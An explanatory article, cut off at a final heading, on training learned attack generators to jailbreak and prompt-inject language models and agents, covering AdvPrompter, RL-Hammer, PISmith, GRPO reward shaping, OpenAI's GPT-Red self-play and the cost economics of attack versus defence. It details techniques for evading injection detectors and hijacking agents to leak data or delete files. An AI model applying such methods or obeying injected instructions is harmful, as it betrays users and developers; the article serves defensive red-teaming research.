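# Learned attack generators and the economics of red-teaming arms races

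## What an attack generator is and how it changes the cost of an attack

An attack generator, or learned attacker, is an AI model that produces inputs which make another AI system break its rules. Before generators existed, people typed such inputs into a chatbot themselves or ran programs that searched for one attack at a time, so each new attack added to the expense. The owner of a generator pays once to train it, and each attack then costs very little. Firms that build language models now use generators to attack their own products. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the one OpenAI used to train its GPT-5.6 model to resist attacks. Real attackers can train generators too, so it is still unclear whether the technique favours attackers or defenders.

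### The target and the ways to attack it

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which gives it many useful abilities and some harmful ones. They then train it further to bring its behaviour closer to what people want. The US standards agency NIST (2025) names two common methods for this: supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where it is rewarded for answers that people prefer. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and follow its developer's instructions. An attack targets the resulting model and any filters around it.

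A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help it has learned to refuse, for instance by rewording the request or presenting it as fiction. Prompt injection means adding instructions that override those of the developer or the user. In direct injection the user types these instructions, while in indirect injection they are in something the model reads as it works, such as a web page, an email or a file. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model may well comply, because it receives the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV as one stream of text, and nothing in its design separates instructions from data.

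Resisting an indirect injection is harder than resisting a jailbreak in one respect. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that a model facing a jailbreak only has to refuse. With an indirect injection, the user's task is innocent, and the poisoned content, such as an email, also holds information the task requires. A model that stops work whenever something looks suspicious would avoid the attack but leave the user's task unfinished.

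Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before others do. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) also include the repair, in which the developer updates the model to avoid the harmful outputs that testers found.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which it works. An ASR means little without the number of tries allowed per test case. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack that succeeds once in a hundred tries has an ASR of 1% with one try and 98% with 392. The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison, in which a new method scored 89% against a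 version of Meta's Llama 2 model and an older method scored 31%. The new method was counted as successful if any of 392 sampled replies was harmful, while the older method had only one reply per request.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model with no jailbreak. With fifty tries per request and very random sampling, the attack success rate (ASR) was 83%, though they note that many of the requests were hardly harmful. The judge that decides whether a reply counts as a failure, usually another model, is another source of error. Two systems that both fail half the time can show ASRs of 60% and 46% if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

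### Training on attacks

Once a developer has attacks that work, they can serve as training material. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image recognition, put the aim into one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

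Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. E is the average over all inputs, θ is the model's adjustable settings, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The attacker's problem is the inner "max", which is to find the most damaging allowed change to each input. The trainer's problem is the outer "min", which is to find the settings that keep the average loss low despite those changes. If the trainer gets the expression close to zero, no attack within S will fool the model.

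That guarantee depends on solving the inner problem properly. For images, S contains changes too small for people to notice, and standard methods search it fairly well. For a language model, S contains any text the attacker can give the model, which nobody can list. The trainer also needs new attacks for many examples, and needs them again as the model changes, so the effort of finding attacks adds directly to the effort of building a defence.

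### From human testers to a model that writes the tests

People are the obvious source of attacks, but they are expensive. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, recruited 324 crowdworkers who made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say harmful things. Nearly all the workers came through a platform that paid $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, each attempt cost $1.50 to $1.90 in wages, and the whole collection cost perhaps $58,000 to $74,000. About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attempts.

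A few months before that study appeared, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had described another method, in which a "red" model wrote test questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. Both the red model and the target were versions of DeepMind's Gopher. In the simplest set-up, the red model received no extra training, only a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions. It wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. That rate is low, but it produced 18,444 failures, while the comparable set from paid human adversaries contained only 2,598 questions in total.

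Perez and colleagues then trained the red model, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, so finding a failure took two or three questions on average, down from 27. The gain was smaller than these figures suggest, because 78% of the questions from the version with that success rate contained the word "invisible". The red model was exploiting one weakness repeatedly, a fault that researchers call mode collapse.

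### Paying once instead of every time

An untrained model with a prompt is already cheaper than a crowdworker. The benefit of training is clearest in comparison with search, the main automated alternative. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) formulates both as mathematical problems. In the search version, a program looks for the text that, when added to one harmful request, makes the target most likely to comply. In slides on the work, Paulus and colleagues say there are often around 100,000 to the power of 20 candidates, a one followed by a hundred zeros. Search methods examine a tiny fraction of these and still take a long time. The program also starts from scratch on each new request, even though the problems have much in common.

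The other version learns a distribution, q(attack | goal), the probability of each possible attack given a goal. The trainer adjusts the generator over many goals until it puts most of the probability on attacks that work. After that, producing an attack for a new goal only requires sampling from the generator, and sampling again gives a different attack. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trains a generator to sample attacks in proportion to their scores, so that it produces many kinds of good attacks as well as the best one.

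Training an attack generator amortizes the cost of attacks, because spending money once on training makes each later attack cost little. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) explains amortization as spreading out the cost of solving many similar problems. It works when the solutions share enough structure for a model to predict them. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it answers without consulting the problem again, and semi-amortized if it still tests and revises. GPT-Red is semi-amortized because it can try drafts on the target before submitting a final attack, which raises both the cost of each attack and its chance of success.

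Once trained, AdvPrompter can write attacks without a new round of optimization for each one. Paulus and colleagues report that training took about 16 hours on two A100 GPUs for targets with seven billion parameters. The trained generator then wrote an attack in one to two seconds, while two search methods took 21 and 23 minutes on average.

AdvPrompter produced attacks faster than the two search methods, but its attacks usually succeeded less often. Against Vicuna-7b, a small open model, the search methods succeeded on 99% and 93% of requests. On requests it had not seen in training, AdvPrompter succeeded on 33% at the first try and 87.5% within ten tries. Against the more resistant Llama 2 chat model, the search methods succeeded on about a fifth to a quarter of requests, while AdvPrompter succeeded on 1% at the first try and 8% within ten. A version of AdvPrompter that started from attacks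 on another model succeeded on 46% of requests to Llama 2 within ten tries.

### The break-even point

The economics need three quantities. Let F be the one-time cost of training the generator, s the cost of finding one attack by search, and g the cost of generating one attack, which includes running the target to check it. Then N attacks cost N × s by search and F + N × g with a generator, and the generator pays off after

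N = F / (s − g)

attacks. As an illustration with invented figures, take F = $10,000, s = $5 and g = $0.05. The generator pays off after 10,000 / 4.95, or about 2,020 attacks.

| Attacks | Cost by search | Cost with a generator | Generator cost per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $2,500 | $10,025 | $20.05 |
| 2,020 | $10,100 | $10,101 | $5.00 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $10,500 | $1.05 |
| 100,000 | $500,000 | $15,000 | $0.15 |

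AdvPrompter's timings let us do the same calculation in minutes instead of dollars. Training took sixteen hours and each search took 21 to 23 minutes, so the generator breaks even after 40 to 50 attacks, provided the searches ran on comparable hardware. That is very few attacks, but the generator was small and the targets were weak ones from 2024.

In the formula, F is a one-time cost. This holds only while the target stays the same or the generator still works on the next version. If each monthly update to the target breaks the generator, its owner has to retrain it every month, and someone who wants 500 attacks a month would do better to keep searching.

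It also counts attacks, but attackers care about successes. If a try costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c / p on average. In the illustration, a generator that succeeds 1% of the time needs an average of a hundred tries at five cents each, so a success costs $5. A search that always succeeds also costs $5 per success, so the generator would never earn back its training cost. At a 10% success rate, a success costs 50 cents, and the generator pays off after about 2,220 successes. Training can therefore save money by making tries cheaper or more likely to succeed. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, the saving came entirely from a higher success rate.

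An average success rate like this is useful to an attacker who will take any success, but it can badly mislead one who wants a particular request answered. If each try had the same 33% chance of success on every request to Vicuna-7b, ten tries would have broken 98% of the requests. AdvPrompter broke 87.5%, so some requests evidently resist it far more than others. For those, the chance of success per try, p, may be close to zero even when the average is high.

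### When an attack is worth making

A cheap attack can still lose money. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) states that, for criminals who are after money, the average gain from an attack must exceed its cost. The average must include failed attacks, and the cost must include finding victims and turning access into cash. In the terms used above, with V for the value of a success, N tries are profitable if N × (p × V − g) is greater than F. With the invented figures, 10,000 tries cost $10,500. At a 1% success rate, they bring 100 successes, so each must be worth more than $105. At 10%, the threshold falls to $10.50.

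Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds little to its cost, with spam as the standard example. Attacks that take effort for each victim are non-scalable, and *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that a targeted attacker has to look for people of unusually high value. A generator tailors every attack to its goal, which used to take effort each time, but its costs grow like those of spam. In the illustration, going from 10,000 attacks to 20,000 adds $500, while search would add $50,000. That should make less valuable targets worth attacking.

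How much a generator changes the economics of an attack depends on the attacker's other costs. Herley observes that stealing bank passwords is fairly easy but getting the money out is hard, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers and thieves must recruit intermediaries who can be used only once or twice. A generator doesn't make getting the money out any easier. The profit condition is also of little help in understanding attackers with other motives, such as someone who wants dangerous technical advice and doesn't care whether the attempt is profitable.

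### The defender's bill

The cost model also applies to a developer who wants attacks as training data. Wallace and colleagues argue that existing collections are so small that models learn to resist only the particular patterns in them and remain open to adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the defence. The strongest search methods, according to He and colleagues, can take hundreds of runs of the target for each task. This is tolerable for a final test of a finished model but impractical for producing thousands of training examples, so developers train one shared generator and use it for all the tasks. At the illustrative prices, 5,000 attacks cost a developer $25,000 by search and $10,250 with a generator. Some developers will pay a far larger F. GPT-Red's training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, which makes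 sense only for an owner with many attacks to make and a valuable product to protect.

An outsider who wants the same 5,000 attacks faces the same prices, so the break-even formula cannot show who gains. That depends mostly on how much each attack in the training data lowers the next attacker's success rate, which the formula leaves out. Mądry's formula shows why this reduction could be smaller than hoped. A generator stands in for the inner "max", and the attacks it finds can be no more damaging than the worst that exist. A model can therefore have a loss near zero against its own developer's generator and still fail against somebody else's.

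People disagree about whether attack generators help attackers or defenders more, and their views fall roughly into three groups. Some think the defender gains more, because a developer can train the model on every attack it finds, then use the tougher model to train a better attacker, a loop that Wallace and colleagues call a "flywheel". Others think the attacker gains more, because models have no firm boundary between instructions and data, as David C stresses, so there will always be another attack that works, and the attacker needs only one. A third group thinks neither side wins, because each side responds to the other's improvements and both keep spending resources to stay roughly where they were.

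## How learned attackers are trained

Which of these views is right depends partly on how hard it is to train a good attack generator and whether a tougher target makes that training harder. Training is difficult mainly because nobody knows in advance which texts will break a given target, so the generator has no correct answers to imitate. It has to find working attacks and learn from them at the same time.

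### Search, then imitate

AdvPrompter, which Paulus and colleagues released in April 2024, gets its training examples from a search program. For each harmful request, the program builds a short addition, one word fragment at a time. The generator suggests 48 fragments for the next position, and the program favours those that lower the score

L = ℓ_target(y | x, q) + λ ℓ_base(q | x)

Here x is the request, q is the added text and y is the opening of a compliant answer. The first term is small when the target is likely to begin its answer with y. The second is small when q reads naturally, as measured by its probability under an ordinary language model, and λ sets the weight of this term. Once the program has found an addition for every request in a batch, the trainer fine-tunes the generator to produce those additions. The improved generator then suggests better fragments in the next search,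 which yields better training examples.

The second term keeps the attacks readable, which matters because a simple filter can block gibberish by measuring perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. On Vicuna-7b, additions from one rival search method had an average perplexity of about 91,000, compared with 12 for AdvPrompter's. Relying on the generator's suggestions also makes the search faster. It checks 48 candidates per fragment, while another search method checks 2,048, and Paulus and colleagues put the total speed-up over that method at about 800 times.

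AdvPrompter also succeeded on between 68% and 100% of requests within ten tries on four open models besides the two targets discussed earlier. Those figures come from a judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases. With GPT-4 as a stricter judge, the ten-try rate on Vicuna-7b fell from 87.5% to 72.8%. Di, He and colleagues (2025) identify one cause in *ProAdvPrompter*. The generator often adds words that make the request harmless, so the target has no reason to refuse it.

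The search also needs the probabilities the target gives to possible words, which commercial services often hide. Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13b, then used it to attack OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its attacks on these models succeeded on the first try more often than attacks transferred from either search method.

These success rates are now mainly of historical interest. Di and colleagues found that a fixed template, with no generator, succeeded on 99% to 100% of requests to the Vicuna and Mistral models, so a high score against those models is weak evidence of a good generator. They also improved the method by adding a phase where the generator trains only on its own successful attacks, mostly on requests where it seldom succeeds. Within ten tries, that version succeeded on 99.7% of requests to Llama 2 and 97.1% to Llama 3. Paulus and colleagues called AdvPrompter's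 results state-of-the-art in 2024, but "highly competitive" in the abstract of their final version, published in 2025.

The AdvPrompter paper also tested a defence. The generator wrote 2,000 attacks against each of two models, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b, and the researchers fine-tuned both models to refuse. On requests outside the training set, the share that succeeded within six tries fell from 81.8% to 3.8% on Vicuna and from 93.3% to 1.9% on Mistral. Scores on a general-knowledge test dropped by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The researchers then resumed training the generator against the fine-tuned models, and it became about a third as effective as it had been against the originals. If that ratio held for Vicuna, the first-try success rate would be around 14%, compared with 0.9% before the generator adapted. A defence can therefore look almost perfect against the attacker that supplied its training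 data but clearly weaker once that attacker is retrained. The experiment covered only one round of defence and renewed attack.

### Rewarding attacks that work

Reinforcement learning doesn't need the target's probabilities, since it needs only a signal of whether an attack worked. Perez and colleagues used it in 2022, but a standard version produced poor attackers when Paulus and colleagues tried it. Reinforcement learning became the leading approach in 2025 and 2026, mostly with a simpler algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

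Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, used GRPO to train RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection generator built on a small Llama model. The generator receives a goal, such as getting an agent to unlock a door, and writes eight candidate injections. A program puts each one into the data that the target reads and checks whether the target carries out the action. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The algorithm then converts each reward r into an advantage:

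A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

Suppose two of the eight candidates succeed. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, so each success lies 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each success gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight work out as follows.

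| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalize |

Rare successes get the most credit. But if all eight candidates fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

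### Targets that give no signal

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each candidate for a given goal succeeds with probability s, a group of K candidates is informative with probability

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With groups of eight attempts, the share of groups the generator can learn from is 90% when its success rate, s, is 25%, 7.7% when s is 1%, and 0.8% when s is 0.1%. At 0.1%, the generator makes about 1,000 attempts for each group it can learn from. It cannot improve at all when s is 0, so a weak generator learns nothing from a very robust target. A strong generator also soon stops learning from a weak target, because nearly all its attempts succeed.

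Wen and colleagues ran into this problem. Plain GRPO reached about 60% success against an undefended Llama model but stayed near zero against models with defences. To address this, they dropped the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, because an attacker doesn't need to stay good at anything else. More importantly, they tested every candidate on an easy target as well as the robust one. A candidate that beats both earns a reward of 1, one that beats only the robust target earns α, one that beats only the easy target earns 1 − α, and the rest earn 0.

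When no candidate beats the robust target, the formula for A still lets the generator learn from the easy one at full strength, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small size of the rewards. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a later paper that tests a defence with RL-Hammer, uses a 3-to-1 weighting, which corresponds to α = 0.75. At that value, if three of eight candidates beat only the easy target and the rest beat neither, the rewards are 0.25 for the three and 0 for the other five. The advantages are +1.29 and −0.77, the same as if each success had earned 1. If instead one candidate beats both targets and two beat only the easy one, the advantages are +2.50 for the double success, +0.19 for each of the two easy ones and −0.58 for each failure, so nearly all the credit goes to the attack that beat the robust target.

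With these changes, RL-Hammer's attacks succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5 on InjecAgent, a test in which the agent has only two tools. On the more realistic AgentDojo test, 51% succeeded against GPT-4o. The practical maximum there was about 63%, because GPT-4o completed only that share of the attacker's tasks when the user asked for them openly. Wen and colleagues also trained the generator to get past filters by adding a reward for escaping detection. A language model that screened for injections caught 85% of the generator's attacks before this training and none afterward, and 97% of the attacks still worked.

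An attacker that rarely succeeds also has a problem that *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls entropy collapse. Entropy measures how varied the generator's output is. With few successes to learn from, the generator copies their wording, its output becomes uniform, and it stops finding anything new. The PISmith system adds an entropy bonus whenever entropy falls below a set level, and the bonus is larger while successes are rare. It also multiplies the advantage of rare successes by up to five. In the group with two successes out of eight, the multiplier is 3, so each success has an advantage of 5.2 instead of 1.73.

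They tested this on Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection. On average across 13 sets of tasks, plain GRPO succeeded on 5% of first tries. The multiplier alone raised that to 9%, the entropy bonus alone to 57%, and the two together to 87%. RL-Hammer succeeded on 48%. PISmith's generator had trained on only 100 examples, all from one of the 13 sets.

A multiplier can't help when no attack succeeds, and an entropy bonus makes a generator try different attacks without indicating which are better. In the experiments for *Climbing the Hill*, RL-Hammer and PISmith both scored 0% against GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. Yin and colleagues addressed this by training a single generator against increasingly robust targets, first the older GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. On a test with 560 injection cases, the finished generator succeeded within ten tries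 in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

The steps in difficulty between targets have to be small. When training skipped Luna, the generator's success rate within ten tries against Terra was 1.6%. When training started with the weaker GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, the rate against Luna was 1.4%. Yin and colleagues therefore check before each stage that the generator already beats the next target occasionally. A target's robustness can stop an attacker from learning, but only if the attacker has no suitable intermediate model to train on first. A company that sells several models of graded robustness may be supplying those intermediate models itself.

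Another solution is to change the reward. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramer, 2026) uses a learned reward that scores candidates by comparison, so one failed attempt can rank above another and the generator can learn before any attack succeeds. The reward also depends on whether the target finishes the user's own task. An attacker or the target's developer can observe this in a test environment they control, but an outsider attacking someone else's product often can't.

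### Attackers that revise as they go

Once trained, RL-Hammer and PISmith write each attack without seeing how the target responds to it. An agent can send a draft, read the response and revise. In symbols, a one-shot generator draws from q(attack | goal), while an agent draws its draft number t from

q(attack_t | goal, attack_1, response_1, …, attack_(t−1), response_(t−1))

Two early systems, PAIR and TAP, use a language model with no special training as the attacker. In PAIR, the attacking model and the target exchange messages over several rounds. In TAP, the attacking model writes several revisions of each draft, and the system drops the unpromising ones and continues from the rest. Both systems start from scratch on every case, so the work per case doesn't fall as the number of cases grows.

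In the *PISmith* experiments, Yin and colleagues counted 44 queries to the target per case for PAIR and 48 for TAP. PISmith used 15,000 queries for training and then ten per case. By the break-even formula, it uses fewer queries in total than PAIR after 15,000 / (44 − 10), or about 440 cases, and fewer than TAP after about 390. It was also far more successful against Meta-SecAlign-8B, where PAIR succeeded in 16% of cases and TAP in 11%. However, all three used the same four-billion-parameter attacker model, and a more capable model might make much better revisions.

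Training an agent on many such exchanges gives it search skills that it can reuse across cases. The agent can learn how to interpret a refusal and what to change after one, and it can apply those lessons to goals and targets that were not in its training. GPT-Red is an agent of this type. Its owner still pays for queries on every case, but later drafts can be better than earlier ones. In an invented example, a generator with a fixed 5% chance of success per try has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten tries. An agent that starts at 5% and gains two percentage points after each failure has a 78% chance.

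One-shot generators also require work for each new target, because they have to be retrained. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* trained a separate RL-Hammer attacker for every model it tested, using 310 goals, eight candidates per goal and 20 passes through the data, or 49,600 attacks per target. Wen and colleagues made 40 passes, or 99,200 attacks, and warn that a provider might notice so many hostile queries and ban the account.

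How often an attacker has to pay this training cost depends on how well the generator transfers to other models, and results vary widely. The RL-Hammer generator that was trained against GPT-4o also succeeded in 56% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in only 1% against GPT-5 and none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The generator from *Climbing the Hill* did better, breaking all six models that Yin and colleagues had kept out of its training. Its success rate within ten tries ranged from 21.8% against Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% against DeepSeek v4 Flash. Further training raised its rate against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released version 1.3, which it described as more resistant to prompt injection, and the same generator scored 73.9% against it without more training. For this generator, the training cost F in the break-even formula was closer to a one-time payment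 than a fee for each update.

### Objectives that reward variety

An ordinary success reward doesn't reward a generator for varying its attacks. If one strategy works 90% of the time and another 60%, a generator that maximizes its average reward will always use the first. This is why most of the questions in Perez and colleagues' experiment contained the same word. In 2025, Wen and colleagues also found that RL-Hammer often settled on a fixed opening and closing that it put around any goal. They note that an attacker could then discard the generator and reuse the opening and closing. This takes the attacker very little effort, but a developer who trains on such attacks repairs only one weakness.

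Several proposals from 2024 change the objective to prevent this. Hong and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, add a bonus for novelty. In simplified form, it is

reward = success + w × (1 − similarity to earlier attacks)

The generator receives less reward each time it repeats an attack, so it has to keep finding new ones. The weight w determines how much attack success the trainer will give up for variety.

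The method in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. If R(x) is the reward for an attack x, the ideal generator produces x with probability

q(x) = R(x) / (sum of R over all attacks)

If two strategies earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the ideal generator uses the first strategy 60% of the time and the second 40%. It keeps using the weaker strategy as long as that strategy earns any reward.

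Rainbow Teaming uses quality-diversity search, which looks for the best example of each kind instead of the best overall. As Paulus and colleagues describe it, people draw up a grid with attack styles along one side and types of harm along the other, and an evolutionary program fills the cells by altering existing attacks. The objective is the sum of every cell's best score, so even a mediocre attack raises the total if its cell was empty, while an attack in a filled cell must beat the best one there to count. Paulus and colleagues object that the search covers only the styles and harms someone thought to put on the grid.

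Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separate the choice of goal from the choice of method. They first generate a wide range of goals automatically, each with its own rules for judging success. The generator then writes a series of attacks for one goal and earns rewards for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attacks in the series. With reinforcement learning on the automatic rewards, indirect prompt injections succeeded about 32% of the time. Training on whole series made the attacks nearly as varied as those from a model given only a prompt with one example. Without this training, writing attacks in series did not make them more varied, even when the generator was prompted for variety.

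A bonus for diversity depends on how the trainer measures diversity, and Wen and colleagues found that generators raised their diversity scores with superficial changes. Newer systems mostly pursue variety in other ways. PISmith's entropy bonus is meant to help the generator find its first working attacks and shrinks as they become common, so by the end of training it gives the generator little incentive to vary its attacks. When the attacker and defender are trained together, as with OpenAI's GPT-Red, the defender learns to resist overused strategies, which then stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to find new ones.

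## The view that learned attackers help the defender more

People who think the defender gains more point first to its greater access to the model. A company building a model can query it as often as it likes, inspect every step of its work and repair it before outsiders see it. An outsider gets only the finished product, usually with a much more limited view of how it works.

An outsider can use a successful attack until the developer notices it, while the developer can train the model on it. If the model learns a general lesson, the fix also covers similar attacks and reaches every user at once. A better generator therefore produces better training data, and the developer can use the resulting, more robust model to train the next generator, as in the flywheel of Wallace and colleagues.

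The cycle continues only if the generator still sometimes beats its targets as they improve. Yin and colleagues had to use a series of commercial models that were increasingly hard to attack, but a developer can use its own older models and checkpoints, which are copies of a new model that it can save at any point in training.

The defender's gain also depends on how much of each repair survives after the attacker retrains. In the AdvPrompter experiment, the retrained generator was about a third as effective as it had been before the repair. If every round kept that ratio, four rounds would cut an 80% success rate to 1%. If attackers instead recovered nine-tenths of their earlier success each time, four rounds would only cut it to 52%. The best evidence over several rounds comes from OpenAI, which has used learned attackers to train several successive models.

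### What GPT-Red is allowed to do

GPT-Red, the generator from that programme, is an agent with a terminal, where it can write files and run code, and a tool that runs the target on a draft attack and reports what the target did. Wallace and colleagues restrict the agent to what they think a realistic attacker could do. It may change a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unimportant files in the target's task, such as a downloaded market report. It may not change anything the target has good reason to trust, such as the user's file of standing instructions.

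GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original content that its attack will alter or replace. It can query the target only a limited number of times. Sometimes it also receives the target's complete run and word probabilities, which is more than many outsiders get. Its goals include leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory. Programs and language-model judges reject any attack that breaks the rules, because otherwise GPT-Red could earn rewards by editing things that no outsider controls.

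The second tool is useful even without training. Wallace and colleagues gave the same untrained attacker a fixed number of queries, to use either independently or in sequence, where it could see earlier results. It succeeded more often in sequence, especially when it had more queries. After training, GPT-Red used the tools in more elaborate ways. In one case it worked out a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the possible numbers, and in another it wrote a program to test several versions of an attack in parallel.

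### The self-play loop

In self-play, attacker and defender train at the same time, each against the other. Earlier researchers had done this with language models on a much smaller scale. In OpenAI's version, both sides start as capable reasoning models, and each round has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, the files that go with it and one defender.
2. It picks a place for the attack, usually a tool response, and gives the attacker a goal and the information it is allowed to have.
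3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The program throws away the test runs.
4. The program checks that the attack follows the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker's reward is zero.
5. The program inserts the attack into the defender's task, and the defender carries on from there.
6. The program scores both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The scoring in step 6 is usually asymmetric. The attacker earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal, while the defender must both resist the attack and finish the user's task. A defender that drops the task, the shortcut He and colleagues warned about, meets only the first requirement. For direct injections the scoring is often symmetric, because a program can check whether the defender broke an instruction. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible,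 and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it.

Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training. The program takes a task in web browsing, email, coding or some other area and lets the attacker alter one piece of it. In image versions, the attacker uses an image generator to produce, for instance, a receipt that contains a malicious link. OpenAI therefore gets new attack scenarios whenever it trains its models for a new kind of work, and outsiders have no comparable supply.

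The number of defenders strongly affected what the attacker learned. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. With many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, it had to probe each one for its weaknesses. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had evidently learned to adapt to its opponent.

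### Evidence from controlled self-play

The clearest evidence for the flywheel comes from experiments that OpenAI ran separately from its product training. The defender was a smaller model from the GPT-5 series, and the attacker was an internal model without the usual training to refuse. In each task, the defender had instructions from its developer, such as never to use a certain word, and the attacker wrote a lower-priority message to try to make the defender break them.

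The experiment compared three attackers as sources of training data: a fixed model with a prompt, the same fixed model with the query tool, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The defender trained against the third attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests outside its training set. This supports the central claim that better attackers make better defenders, at least on tasks where a program can check who won.

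During self-play, the attacker's success rate rose, fell when the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and rose again when it found another. Simple attacks appeared early and complicated ones later. A cycling race, in which old strategies return once the defender stops guarding against them, could also produce this pattern. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues saved checkpoints of both sides throughout a run and tested attackers from different stages against defenders from different stages. In a cycling race, late attackers would do badly against some early defenders because they would no longer produce the attacks that used to work. But later attackers were almost always better against every defender checkpoint. An attacker trained against fixed defenders did well mainly against those defenders and was more likely to repeat one strategy.

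The checkpoint test is good evidence that the attacker accumulated skill, but it doesn't show whether the attacker or the defender gained more. An attacker that improves against every version of the defender could be pulling ahead or falling behind, depending on how fast the defender improves. The test also covers only one type of task in a single run, and a longer run might start to cycle.

### How GPT-Red compares with human attackers

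To make GPT-Red, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it in all the environments against a range of models up to and including GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

They then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which the security company Gray Swan organized in late 2025 with AI developers and British and American government institutes. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The 8,648 successful attacks worked out at $4.63 of prize money each.

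The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants didn't run out of working attacks. They had an easier job than real attackers, because they could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

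According to OpenAI's post on the work by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13% when the company recreated the competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. The human figure is surprisingly low. In the original competition, even Claude Opus 4.5, the model broken in the fewest scenarios, failed in 13 of 37 (35%). The 13% is probably the average success rate of individual human attacks, since the paper reports average success rates and describes replacing each human-written attack with a generated one. If so, the comparison is between GPT-Red after several drafts and one typical human attack, and a large group of people would do much better than 13%.

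Part of GPT-Red's lead also comes from the query tool. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without the tool and much better with it. Training helped further, most clearly on hard problems. On ten data-theft tasks outside GPT-Red's training set, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

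### From GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6

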